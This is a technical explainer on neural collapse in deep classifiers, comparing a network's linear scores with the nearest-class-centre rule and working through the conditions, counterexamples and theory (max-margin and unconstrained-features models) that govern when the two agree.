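# The nearest-class-centre rule in trained deep networks: when it holds and when it fails

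## Two ways to classify: linear scores and distance to class means

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" and "bird". It learns from training examples, which are inputs already labelled with the right class. Most such networks compute a score for every class and choose the class with the highest score. The nearest-class-centre rule, a much older method, instead averages the training examples of each class and puts a new input in the class whose average is closest.

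The two methods can pick different classes for the same input. But Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported that as training continues, image classifiers come to classify almost as if they followed the nearest-class-centre rule, although nobody designed them to. Researchers have since studied why this happens and when it fails.

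### How a network scores and learns

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. All the layers before the last work towards a single vector of p numbers, the feature h. The last layer is the linear classifier. For each class c it stores a weight vector w_c, also p numbers long, and one further number b_c, the bias. The score of class c is

$$w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

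where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The network picks the class with the highest score.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a network's features have two entries each. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, −1) for bird, and the biases are 0, 0.5 and 0. An input with the feature (2, 1) scores 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −3 for bird, so the network classifies it as cat.

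Training sets these numbers, along with all the numbers inside the earlier layers. It does so by many small adjustments that reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing on the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. Writing s_c for the score of class c and y for the right class, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}$$

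The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. If the toy input really is a cat, that probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. The loss is well above zero even though the network has predicted the right class. Doubling every weight and bias would not change the predicted class, but it would cut the loss to 0.31.

The loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. The weights could then grow without limit, but weight decay, a penalty on their squared size, limits their growth. Papyan and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.0005 for six of their seven image datasets and to 0.0001 for ImageNet, the largest.

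The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the terminal phase of training is the part after this error reaches about zero. Image collections contain some wrong labels that a network may never fit, so Papyan and colleagues dated the start of the phase from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. They stopped training after 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet.

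### Class means and the nearest centre

Pass all the training examples of one class through the network and average their features. The result is the class mean, or class centre:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} h_{i,c}$$

Here n_c is the number of training examples in class c, and h_{i,c} is the feature of the i-th example in that class. The global mean μ_G is the average of the class means, as in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026). Papyan and colleagues instead averaged all the training features, which gives the same result when the classes are the same size, as theirs were. The two averages can differ when class sizes differ. With two classes of 900 and 100 examples, the average of all features is nine times closer to the large class's mean than to the small one's, while the average of the class means is halfway between them.

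The nearest-class-centre rule assigns an input with feature h to the class

$$\arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$$

which is the class whose mean is the shortest straight-line (Euclidean) distance away. Suppose the class means in the toy network are (4, 0) for cat, (1, 2) for dog and (−2, −2) for bird. The feature (2, 1) lies 2.24 from the cat mean, 1.41 from the dog mean and 5 from the bird mean. The rule picks dog, and the linear classifier picked cat. Both methods sort the three class means themselves correctly, so neither is obviously broken. They draw the border between cat and dog in different places.

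The rule is decades older than deep networks. Statisticians call it the nearest centroid classifier, and in text classification it is called Rocchio. Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002), in *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, used it to distinguish four types of childhood tumour. Each sample was a list of activity levels for 2,308 genes. They averaged the 63 training samples within each class and assigned each new sample to the class with the nearest average. This misclassified 5 of 20 test samples. A refined version, which pulls the class averages towards the overall average until uninformative genes drop out, classified all 20 correctly using 43 genes.

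The rule can fail when a class forms separate clusters. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Rocchio classification* gives the example of documents about Burma, which changed its name to Myanmar in 1989. These documents may form two clusters, and their average may fall in a gap that contains no documents. The rule works well when classes are roughly spheres of similar radius. We can't expect word counts or gene activities to have this structure, because they are measured rather than learned, but training shapes a network's features.

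*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) shows that ranking classes by squared distance to their means is equivalent to using a linear classifier with weight vector 2μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖² for each class c. Whether a network's own weights and biases give the same class boundaries depends on their directions and sizes.

### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues described four things that happen together in the terminal phase of training and called the pattern neural collapse. The last of the four is the match with the nearest-class-centre rule. Later papers call the four parts NC1 to NC4.

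1. Variability collapse (NC1). The features of each class shrink onto their class mean. In symbols, $\Sigma_W \to 0$, where the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$ over all training examples.

2. Simplex geometry (NC2). Seen from the global mean, the class means become equally distant and spread out as evenly as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches the same value: $\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$. That is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The name for such an arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.

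3. Self-duality (NC3). Each weight vector lines up with its class mean, measured from the global mean: $w_c \approx \alpha(\mu_c-\mu_G)$, with one positive number α for all classes, and the approximation improves as training goes on.

4. The nearest-class-centre rule (NC4). The linear classifier's pick approaches the nearest centre's pick: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

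The arrows describe a limit that a real network does not reach. When training stops, its features still scatter a little and its angles differ slightly from their limiting values.

NC4 also differs in kind from the other three properties. Variability collapse, simplex geometry and self-duality describe the positions of vectors that come from the training data or the linear classifier. NC4 describes decisions, which can be about any input, including one the network wasn't trained on. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) lists only the three geometric properties and treats the rule as their consequence. That works in the limit, but for an actual network someone has to count how often the linear classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule agree.

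### Three ways to score the rule

There are three different things to count, and papers often report one of them under a name that suggests another.

The agreement rate on training data is the share of training examples on which the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule pick the same class. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) uses a definition of this kind. The agreement rate on unseen data is the same share measured on inputs held back from training, with the class means still computed from the training examples. Papyan and colleagues used test images in this way, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, also defines NC4 on test points. Nearest-centre accuracy is the share of inputs that the rule labels correctly, regardless of what the linear classifier predicts.

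The nearest-centre rule's agreement with the network is easy to confuse with its accuracy, as in Kothapalli's (2022) review, *Neural Collapse*. The review defines NC4 in words as a property of any new test point, but its formula counts the training examples on which the two methods disagree. The text below the formula then describes that count as the fraction of points the nearest-centre rule misclassifies. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, use separate formulas for the "matching rate" between the rule and the network and for the rule's accuracy.

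On training data in the terminal phase, confusing agreement with the network and correctness does no harm, because the network classifies essentially every training example correctly. On unseen data the two differ, as the table illustrates with ten invented test inputs.

| Input | True class | Linear classifier | Nearest centre | Same pick? | Nearest centre right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | yes | yes |
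| 2 | cat | cat | cat | yes | yes |
| 3 | cat | dog | dog | yes | no |
| 4 | cat | dog | cat | no | yes |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | yes | yes |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | yes | yes |
| 7 | dog | bird | bird | yes | no |
| 8 | bird | bird | bird | yes | yes |
| 9 | bird | bird | cat | no | no |
| 10 | bird | dog | cat | no | no |

The agreement rate is 7 out of 10, and the nearest-centre rule and the linear classifier each have an accuracy of 6 out of 10. Inputs 3 and 7 raise the agreement rate because both methods make the same mistake on them. On input 4 they disagree because the rule is right and the linear classifier is wrong. A paper that compared only the two accuracies would miss that the methods disagree on three of the ten inputs.

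Agreement and nearest-centre accuracy can differ by at most the linear classifier's error rate, because on any input the linear classifier gets right, the nearest-centre rule agrees with it exactly when the rule is also right. For a network with 99.9% accuracy on its training data, the limit is 0.1 percentage points. For one with 60% accuracy on unseen data, it is 40 points, so mistaking one measure for the other could badly mislead a reader.

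Papers also differ in how they measure NC4. *Linguistic Collapse* counts agreements between the two rules, whereas *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* counts disagreements, so an NC4 of 0.95 in the first would describe the same behaviour as 0.05 in the second. Some researchers also apply the nearest-class-mean rule to the output of an earlier layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) measures the share of inputs for which the class with the nearest mean at a given layer differs from the network's final prediction.

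### What the rule would explain

A feature in a real network can have hundreds of entries, so each class score is a sum of hundreds of products, which is hard to interpret. If the nearest-class-centre rule holds, we can say that the network classified a photograph as a cat because its feature is closer to the average cat feature than to the average for any other class. With ten classes, there are ten averages to compare. Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability as one benefit of neural collapse, and Tibshirani and colleagues recommended their tumour classifier partly because it "is easy to understand and interpret".

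Some networks are built to classify by distance. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class a fixed anchor point and uses the negative distance to that anchor as the class score. Distance then explains each prediction exactly, because it determines the prediction. For an ordinary network, the rule is a description added afterwards, and it is only as good as its rate of agreement with the network on the kind of input being explained. The rule's accuracy doesn't measure this agreement. On input 4 in the table, the rule gives the correct label but doesn't explain why the network chose dog.

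Even if the two rules always agreed, distances to class means would explain only the last step, from feature to class, and the layers that produced the feature would be as hard to interpret as before. Collapse may also destroy detail that a person would want. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, study networks that explain a choice by comparing parts of an image with several learned examples, or prototypes, of each class. They argue that as the features of a class shrink to one point, its prototypes drift to that same point, and the network uses the same patch of the image as evidence several times. For a bird, three prototypes might all match the beak and none the wing.

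## When the two rules must agree: weights, biases and norms

To see why the nearest-class-centre rule is equivalent to a linear classifier, expand the squared distance from a feature h to a class mean:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\,\mu_c\cdot h+\|\mu_c\|^2$$

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so it can't affect which mean is nearest. Drop it and divide the rest by −2, and the smallest distance becomes the largest score:

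$$\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\|=\arg\max_c\left(\mu_c\cdot h-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2\right)$$

The weight vector for class c is the class mean, and the bias is minus half the mean's squared length. In the toy network with class means (4, 0) for cat, (1, 2) for dog and (−2, −2) for bird, the biases are −8, −2.5 and −4. The feature (2, 1) scores 0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −10 for bird, so the predicted class is dog, the same as when we measured the distances.

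Comparing a network with the nearest-class-centre rule therefore means comparing two linear classifiers on the same features, one learned in training and the other defined by the class means.

### Conditions that guarantee agreement

Some changes to a linear classifier never alter which class it picks. Multiplying every weight and bias by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order, and so does adding the same constant to every bias. Adding the same vector v to every weight vector also keeps the order, because it changes every class's score by the same amount, v·h.

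Apply all these changes to the rule's own weights and biases, and the result is a whole family of linear classifiers:

$$w_c=\alpha\mu_c+v,\qquad b_c=\beta-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2,\qquad \alpha>0$$

The numbers α and β and the vector v must be the same for all classes. Any classifier of this form agrees with the nearest-class-centre rule at every point of the feature space, including points that no real input would map to.

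Self-duality, the third property of neural collapse, fits the condition on the weights. It makes each weight vector proportional to the centred mean μ_c − μ_G, which is the case v = −αμ_G. The biases must then be

$$b_c=\beta'-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2-\alpha\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot\mu_G$$

where β′ is again one constant for all classes. Simplex geometry makes the centred means equally long, so the middle term is also the same for every class. The last term can still differ between classes, and self-duality puts no condition on the biases at all. *Linguistic Collapse* describes the nearest-class-centre rule as "implied by" the other three properties. That is true only if the biases also take the right values, or if the last term happens to vanish.

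A two-class example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the class means are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), so the global mean is (1, 0) and the centred means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The network uses the centred means as weight vectors and has no biases, and every training feature equals its class mean. This network has complete variability collapse and exact self-duality. It also has simplex geometry, which for two classes only requires two opposite vectors of equal length.

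The feature (0.5, 0) scores 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, so the linear classifier picks class 1. It is 2.5 from the mean of class 1 and 1.5 from the mean of class 2, so the nearest-class-centre rule picks class 2. The classifier's border is where the first coordinate is 0, and the rule's is where it is 1, halfway between the means, so the two disagree on every feature between these borders.

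The formula above gives the missing biases, −2 for class 1 and 2 for class 2. With them, the scores of (0.5, 0) become −1 and 1, so both methods pick class 2. The border moves to 1, and the two methods now agree at every point.

Adjusting the biases can't always make the classifier agree with the nearest-class-centre rule. Suppose the class means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases. Each weight vector points along its class mean, but the one for class 1 is twice as long as the other. The feature (0.6, 1) scores 1.2 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, so the classifier picks class 1. The feature's distances to the means are about 1.08 and 0.6, so the nearest-centre rule picks class 2. The classifier's border is the line on which the second coordinate is twice the first, while the rule's border is the line on which they are equal. Changing the biases shifts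 the classifier's border without turning it, so the two lines would still cross.

### Whether the conditions are also necessary

Suppose the two methods agree everywhere, and take two classes i and j whose regions touch. Both methods must draw the same border between them. An equation for a flat border stays true when we multiply both sides by any number, so matching borders only require

$$w_i-w_j=\lambda_{ij}(\mu_i-\mu_j)$$

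for some positive λ_ij, along with a matching difference between the biases. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, exploit this freedom to rescale each border separately in a test of whether a given set of regions could come from a linear classifier.

So far each pair of classes has its own λ. If a third class k borders both i and j, the three λs must be equal unless the three class means lie on one line. This is because the differences w_i − w_j, w_j − w_k and w_k − w_i add up to zero, and so do the matching differences between the means. Repeating the argument from neighbour to neighbour gives the same value, α, for every class, and v and β follow from it.

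Van der Jagt, Jongbloed and Vittorietti (2026) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Inverting Poisson-Laguerre tessellations*. Materials scientists use Laguerre tessellations to model the grains in metals, and these tessellations divide space exactly as a linear classifier does. The theorem assumes at least two dimensions, no empty regions and points in general position, which excludes, for example, three points on a line. For finite sets of points, the same argument works inside a bounded part of space. The easier direction was already known. Bourne, Pearce and Roper (2024) restate it in *Inverting Laguerre tessellations*, where they note that one can stretch and shift all the points together without moving any border, provided one adjusts the numbers attached to them.

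The result excludes class means that all lie on one line because it can fail there. If three class means are at −2, 0 and 2 on a number line, the rule's borders are at −1 and 1. A classifier with weights −1, 0 and 5 and biases −1, 0 and −5 has the same borders. Its weights are not a stretched and shifted copy of the means, since the means are equally spaced but the gaps between the weights are 1 and 5. This is possible because the two outer classes share no border, so their λs can differ.

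In a simplex, no three corners lie on a line, and every pair of classes shares a border. For a network with simplex geometry, the conditions on weights and biases are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the two rules to agree everywhere.

Agreement on real inputs is a weaker requirement than agreement everywhere in feature space. The features of actual images may fill a small part of that space, and two classifiers can choose the same class for all of them while their borders differ elsewhere. The two rules can therefore have a high agreement rate on 10,000 test images even when the weights and biases break the conditions.

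### Voronoi cells and power diagrams

The nearest-class-centre rule divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells. Each cell contains the points closer to one class mean than to any other, and each border lies halfway between two means, at right angles to the line joining them.

A linear classifier draws a more general pattern, a power diagram. Each class has a site u_c and a number r_c², and a point goes to the class for which ‖h − u_c‖² − r_c² is smallest. A larger r_c² enlarges the region of class c at its neighbours' expense. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams*, give the translation from a linear classifier:

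$$u_c=\tfrac12 w_c,\qquad r_c^2=b_c+\tfrac14\|w_c\|^2$$

Substituting these gives ‖h‖² minus the class score, so the class with the highest score has the smallest value. r_c² can be negative even though it is written as a square, and only its differences between classes matter. When all the r_c² are equal, the power diagram becomes a Voronoi diagram.

Van der Jagt and colleagues picture each site as a crystal that starts to grow at its own time, with every point belonging to the crystal that reaches it first. If all the crystals start together, they produce Voronoi cells. Raising the bias of a class in a linear classifier corresponds to starting its crystal earlier.

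A linear classifier may never predict one of its classes. For example, if the features are one-dimensional and three classes have weights 1, −1 and 0 and biases 0, 0 and −1, the third class always scores −1 while one of the others scores at least 0. The nearest-class-centre rule predicts every class somewhere as long as the class means are distinct, because each mean is closest to itself. *Power diagrams and Morse Theory* notes a related difference, that in a power diagram a site may lie inside another site's cell.

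A classifier whose regions are Voronoi cells follows the nearest-class-centre rule only if its sites give the same cells as the class means. The sites can differ from the means by a common stretch and shift, provided the boundaries stay in place. For example, the classifier with weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and no biases has sites (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and equal values of r_c², so it assigns each point to the nearest site. If the class means are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), this is not the nearest-class-centre rule, because the classifier's boundary is where the first coordinate equals 0 and the boundary between the class means is where it equals 1.

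Ma and colleagues ran a few-shot learning experiment that separates the two requirements. In few-shot learning, a network trained on some classes must sort images from five new ones after seeing only one or five examples of each. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on frozen features, one ordinary and one with each bias fixed at −¼‖w_c‖², so that its decision regions were Voronoi cells around the points w_c/2. They also applied the nearest-class-centre rule.

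Across three image collections, fixing the biases changed accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the learned centres with the class means lowered accuracy by between 0.14 and 1.06 points, with margins of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. In that setting, the position of the centres seems to have mattered more than whether the biases were fixed. But these figures measure accuracy, and Ma and colleagues didn't report how often the classifiers picked the same class.

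### The proof for squared loss

Papyan and colleagues supported their measurements with two proofs. Both assume that the features have already collapsed onto a simplex, and show that self-duality and the nearest-class-centre rule follow. Neither proof explains why the features collapse. Theories that let the features change during training address that question.

One of the proofs replaces cross-entropy with squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the class scores and a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. It builds on a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. They held the features fixed and worked out the best weights and biases exactly. With C classes of equal size, these are

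$$w_c=\frac1C\,\Sigma_T^{\dagger}(\mu_c-\mu_G),\qquad b_c=\frac1C-w_c\cdot\mu_G$$

Here Σ_T is the total covariance, which measures how far the training features spread around the global mean in each direction. The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_T only in directions where the features vary.

Papyan and colleagues then add the collapse.

1. Variability collapse removes the scatter within classes, so all the remaining spread comes from the differences between class means.
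2. Simplex geometry makes that spread equal in every direction that the centred means occupy. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse then only rescales a centred mean, and w_c = α(μ_c − μ_G) with one positive α. This is self-duality.
3. The bias becomes 1/C − α(μ_c − μ_G)·μ_G, and the score becomes 1/C + α(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G).
4. Since the centred means are equally long, the largest such score belongs to the nearest class mean.

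The bias formula corrects for the global mean by subtracting it from every feature before the weights act, so the global mean's position makes no difference. For the means (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the formulas give α = 1/8, weights (0.25, 0) and (−0.25, 0), and biases 0.25 and 0.75. The border is where the first coordinate equals 1, as in the nearest-class-centre rule, and each class mean scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

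The proof is sound, but it is about squared loss, while Papyan and colleagues trained their networks with cross-entropy.

### The max-margin proof and the global mean

For cross-entropy they relied on Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Gradient descent is the basic form of training, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues studied it on fixed features that some linear classifier can separate without error, with no weight decay. The weights grow forever, but their direction settles. It approaches the max-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that still give the right class a lead of at least 1 on every training example:

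$$\min\sum_c\|w_c\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h_{i,c}\ge 1\ \text{ for every example and every wrong class } c'$$

This problem has no biases.

Papyan and colleagues put collapsed features into it. Write m_c for the centred mean μ_c − μ_G. Their constraints become (w_c − w_c′)·m_c ≥ 1 for every pair of classes. Adding up the constraints over all pairs, and using the fact that the centred means sum to zero, leaves a single requirement:

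$$\sum_c w_c\cdot m_c\ge C-1$$

The shortest weights that satisfy it are proportional to the centred means. These weights give a lead of exactly 1 for every pair, so they satisfy the original constraints and must be the solution. This proves self-duality. Papyan and colleagues write that the nearest-class-centre rule follows by an argument similar to the one for squared loss.

This proof has a gap. If every feature has collapsed onto its class mean, the h in the constraints should become μ_c, but the proof uses μ_c − μ_G. This changes each constraint by (w_c − w_c′)·μ_G. For the self-dual weights, this term vanishes for every pair only when the global mean is zero or orthogonal to all the centred means. The last step needs the same assumption, because the squared-loss argument used the bias to remove the global mean and the max-margin classifier has no bias.

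The class means (3, 0) and (−1, 0) are a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The bias-free max-margin weights are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so the correct class's score leads by 3 at the first mean and by exactly 1 at the second. The features have collapsed, the centred means form a simplex and the weights align with them. But the linear classifier's border is at 0 and the nearest-class-centre border is at 1, so the two rules disagree about (0.5, 0).

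With simplex geometry, the global mean is at right angles to the centred means exactly when the original class means μ_c are all equally long. This can happen even when the global mean isn't zero. For example, the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) have global mean (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to both centred means. In a ResNet, one of the three network types in the 2020 experiments, each entry of the feature is an average of numbers that are never negative, so the global mean can't be zero unless every feature is zero. It could still be at right angles to the centred means, since with ten classes these span only nine of several hundred dimensions. Later work sometimes states the missing assumption openly. *POUR* (2025), which proposes a method for making a network forget a class, assumes that the class means sum to zero before deriving a nearest-mean rule without biases.

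The two rules agree if the max-margin problem includes a bias for each class and does not penalise the biases. The biases can then offset the global mean, the sum over pairs works as before, and the solution has self-dual weights and exactly the biases that the nearest-class-centre rule requires.

Gradient descent doesn't solve quite that problem. Soudry and colleagues point out that training a bias in the usual way adds its square to the quantity being minimised. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, give the version for many classes, which minimises

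$$\sum_c\|w_c\|^2+\rho\sum_c b_c^2$$

with a factor ρ that depends on the step sizes for weights and biases and equals 1 when they are the same. Large biases are therefore expensive, and the correction can stop short. For the means (3, 0) and (−1, 0) with ρ = 1, it happens to be complete, and the border lands at 1. Move the mean of class 1 out to (5, 0) and the halfway point moves to 2, but the border stays at 1. The cheapest solution has a bias difference of only 0.5, and class 1 already has more than enough of a lead.

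The max-margin limit is also a long way off in practice. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction of the weights approaches it at a rate of about 1/log t after t training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap. They also note that weight decay that does not shrink to zero generally leads to a different solution, and Papyan and colleagues trained with weight decay. The max-margin theorem of Papyan and colleagues is best read as a proof for an idealised case with a well-placed global mean. It doesn't establish that the networks they measured had to follow the nearest-class-centre rule.

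### Why training data barely test the rule

These problems need not show up on the training examples. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly and each training feature equals its class mean. The linear classifier then returns the correct label by assumption. The nearest-class-centre rule also returns it, because each feature is at distance zero from its own class mean and farther from every other. The two rules therefore agree on every training example, whatever the weights and biases.

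The two rules can agree on training data even if the features haven't collapsed completely. By the triangle inequality, the nearest-class-centre rule is right about any feature whose distance to its own class mean is less than half the distance from that mean to the nearest other mean. So if the clusters are moderately tight and the training error is near zero, the two rules agree on almost all the training data. High agreement on training data is therefore good evidence of clustering, but very little evidence about how the weights and biases are arranged.

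Without the assumption of correct classification, the two rules can disagree. Suppose the class means are (5, 0) and (3, 0), the weights are the centred means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and there are no biases, with the first three properties of neural collapse holding exactly. The mean of class 2 then scores 3 for class 1 and −3 for class 2, so the network misclassifies every training example of class 2, while the nearest-class-centre rule classifies them all correctly.

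A good test of agreement needs features that lie away from the class means. In the network with means (3, 0) and (−1, 0) and no biases, the mean of class 2 is 1 away from the classifier's border and 2 away from the nearest-class-centre rule's border. Both give the same label to any feature within 1 of that mean. They can disagree only beyond that distance, on the side facing class 1. Unseen images are more likely than training images to have features that far from the mean, so the agreement rate on unseen data is more informative.

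### What can cause a disagreement

When the two rules differ, they do so because of one or more of the quantities in the conditions. In each example in the table, everything not mentioned is as it would be under neural collapse.

| Cause | What is wrong | Effect on the borders |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal biases | The differences between biases are not the ones the class means require | Borders shift sideways, staying parallel to the rule's |
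| Uncorrected global mean | The weights follow the centred means, but the biases ignore the global mean | Borders shift sideways, as with means (3, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| Unequal mean norms | Some centred means are longer than others, and the biases don't allow for it | Borders shift towards the shorter mean |
| Unequal weight norms | The weights don't keep the proportions of the means | Borders tilt, as with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
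| Misaligned weights | The differences between weights point in other directions than the differences between means | Borders tilt |

If the weights satisfy their condition, equal biases make the two rules agree only when the original class means all have the same length. Biases can become unequal during training or through deliberate changes afterwards. Mor and Carmon study logit adjustment, a method for handling rare classes that subtracts a multiple of log n_c from the bias of each class, where n_c is its number of training examples. This leaves the weights unchanged but moves the borders away from the rare classes and towards the common ones. Depending on where the borders started, the shift can create or remove a disagreement with the nearest-class-centre rule.

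Unequal mean norms can make the two rules disagree even when the global mean is zero. For example, the means (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero. With these means as weights and no biases, the feature (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.4 for class 1, −0.1 for class 2 and −0.3 for class 3, so the linear classifier picks class 1. The feature's distances to the three means are 1.80, 1.50 and 1.63, so the nearest-class-centre rule picks class 2. The weights are perfectly self-dual, but the means lack simplex geometry.

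Whether unequal weight norms make a classifier disagree with the nearest-class-centre rule depends on the class means. For example, if the class means are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), a classifier that uses them as its weights has very unequal norms, but it agrees with the rule everywhere when its biases are −4.5 and −0.5. Ordinary training does not force the norms and biases to take values that make the two rules agree. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier on frozen features, leaves both the weight magnitudes and the biases free.

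Misaligned weights may be an advantage. The Webb and Lowe formula multiplies the centred mean by Σ_T†, which shrinks directions in which the features vary a lot. If the features of each class scatter widely in one direction and narrowly in another, the best weights favour the narrow direction, while the nearest-class-centre rule treats all directions alike. *POUR* gives a version of this point for Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ. The weights that minimise errors are then Σ⁻¹μ_c, and they reduce to the nearest-mean rule when the scatter is equal in all directions. In a network whose features still scatter unevenly, a disagreement can mean that the linear classifier has learned something about the noise that distances to the means leave out.

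### How feature length changes the choice

Multiply a feature by a positive number t, so that its direction stays the same and only its length changes. The two scores for class c become

$$t\,(w_c\cdot h)+b_c\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,(\mu_c\cdot h)-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$$

for the linear classifier and for the nearest-class-centre rule. When t is small, the constants decide. The linear classifier picks the class with the largest bias, and the rule picks the class whose mean is closest to the origin. When t is large, the constants hardly matter, and each method picks the class whose weight vector or mean has the largest dot product with h.

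In a linear classifier without biases, a feature's length doesn't affect its predicted class. With means (3, 0) and (−1, 0), such a classifier assigns every feature (t, 0) with t > 0 to class 1. The nearest-class-centre rule assigns the feature to class 2 when t < 1 and to class 1 when t > 1, so in this direction the two disagree only on short features.

Take class means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and classifier weights (2, 0) and (0, 1). Changing a feature vector's length without changing its direction doesn't affect either rule's prediction, because the classifier has no biases and the means are equally long. The classifier assigns (0.06, 0.1), (0.6, 1) and (60, 100) to the first class, while the nearest-centre rule assigns all three to the second. More generally, if the classifier's border is only shifted from the nearest-centre border, the rules disagree in a strip of constant width, and lengthening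 a feature vector will usually move it out of the strip. If the border is tilted, they disagree in a wedge that gets wider further out.

Some networks rescale every feature and every class mean to length 1. The nearest mean is then the one at the smallest angle to the feature, so the nearest-class-centre rule amounts to comparing cosines. A linear classifier would agree with this rule on every input if its biases were equal, its weight vectors had equal length, and each weight vector pointed along its class's rescaled mean.

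## What theory predicts when classes are equal in size

The conditions for agreement don't establish whether training produces weights, biases and class means that meet them. Papyan and colleagues assume collapsed features in their proofs. Later theorists let the features vary as well, in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### The unconstrained features model

A real network can change a feature only by changing the weights in its earlier layers. The unconstrained features model leaves out those layers and treats the feature of every training example as a list of numbers that training can set directly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) justify this simplification in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* by arguing that modern networks have so many parameters that they can give their training examples almost any features.

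With C classes of n examples each, and N = Cn examples in all, training in this model minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L(h_{i,c})+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_c\|w_c\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\|h_{i,c}\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\sum_c b_c^2$$

over all weights, features and biases at once. Here 𝓛 is the loss on one example, such as cross-entropy, and the three λs set the strength of weight decay on the weights, the features and the biases. Ordinary training doesn't penalise features. It penalises the weights of the earlier layers, and the λ_H term stands in for that.

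Zhu and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy, every point where the gradient of this objective vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle from which the loss decreases in some direction. Training that escapes these saddles therefore reaches a global minimum, so in this model it is enough to know what the global minima look like.

### The minima for cross-entropy

*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) restates a 2022 theorem by Zhou and colleagues that describes these minima when features have at least C − 1 entries. All features of a class are identical and equal that class's weight vector times a constant shared by all classes. The weight vectors form a simplex, the class means average to zero, and the biases are all equal. The theorem also covers two common variants of cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. It is informative as long as the penalties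 are weak enough that setting everything to zero doesn't minimise the loss.

The classifier weights are w_c = αμ_c, with α = √(nλ_H/λ_W). Because the class means have equal length, the classifier agrees with the nearest-class-centre rule at every point of the feature space exactly when its biases are equal, which the theorem guarantees.

The off-centre global mean that made the max-margin proof fail can't occur here. The reason is simple when the biases carry no penalty. If the global mean is not zero, we can shift all the features by the same amount so that they average to zero, and adjust the biases to keep every score the same. This leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the feature penalty, so the original arrangement was not a minimum.

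In a ResNet, however, features are never negative, so they cannot have the zero mean in the theorem. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, solved the model with non-negative features and no biases. In their solution, the class means have equal length and are at right angles to one another, and each weight vector is proportional to its class mean minus the global mean. Because the class means have equal length, the rule again requires only that the biases be equal. Here they are all zero, so the rule holds in this case too.

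### Squared loss, with a bias and without

With C classes, the targets of squared loss (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) average 1/C, and either the biases or the features must supply that average. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show how the average comes less from the biases and more from the features as the bias penalty grows.

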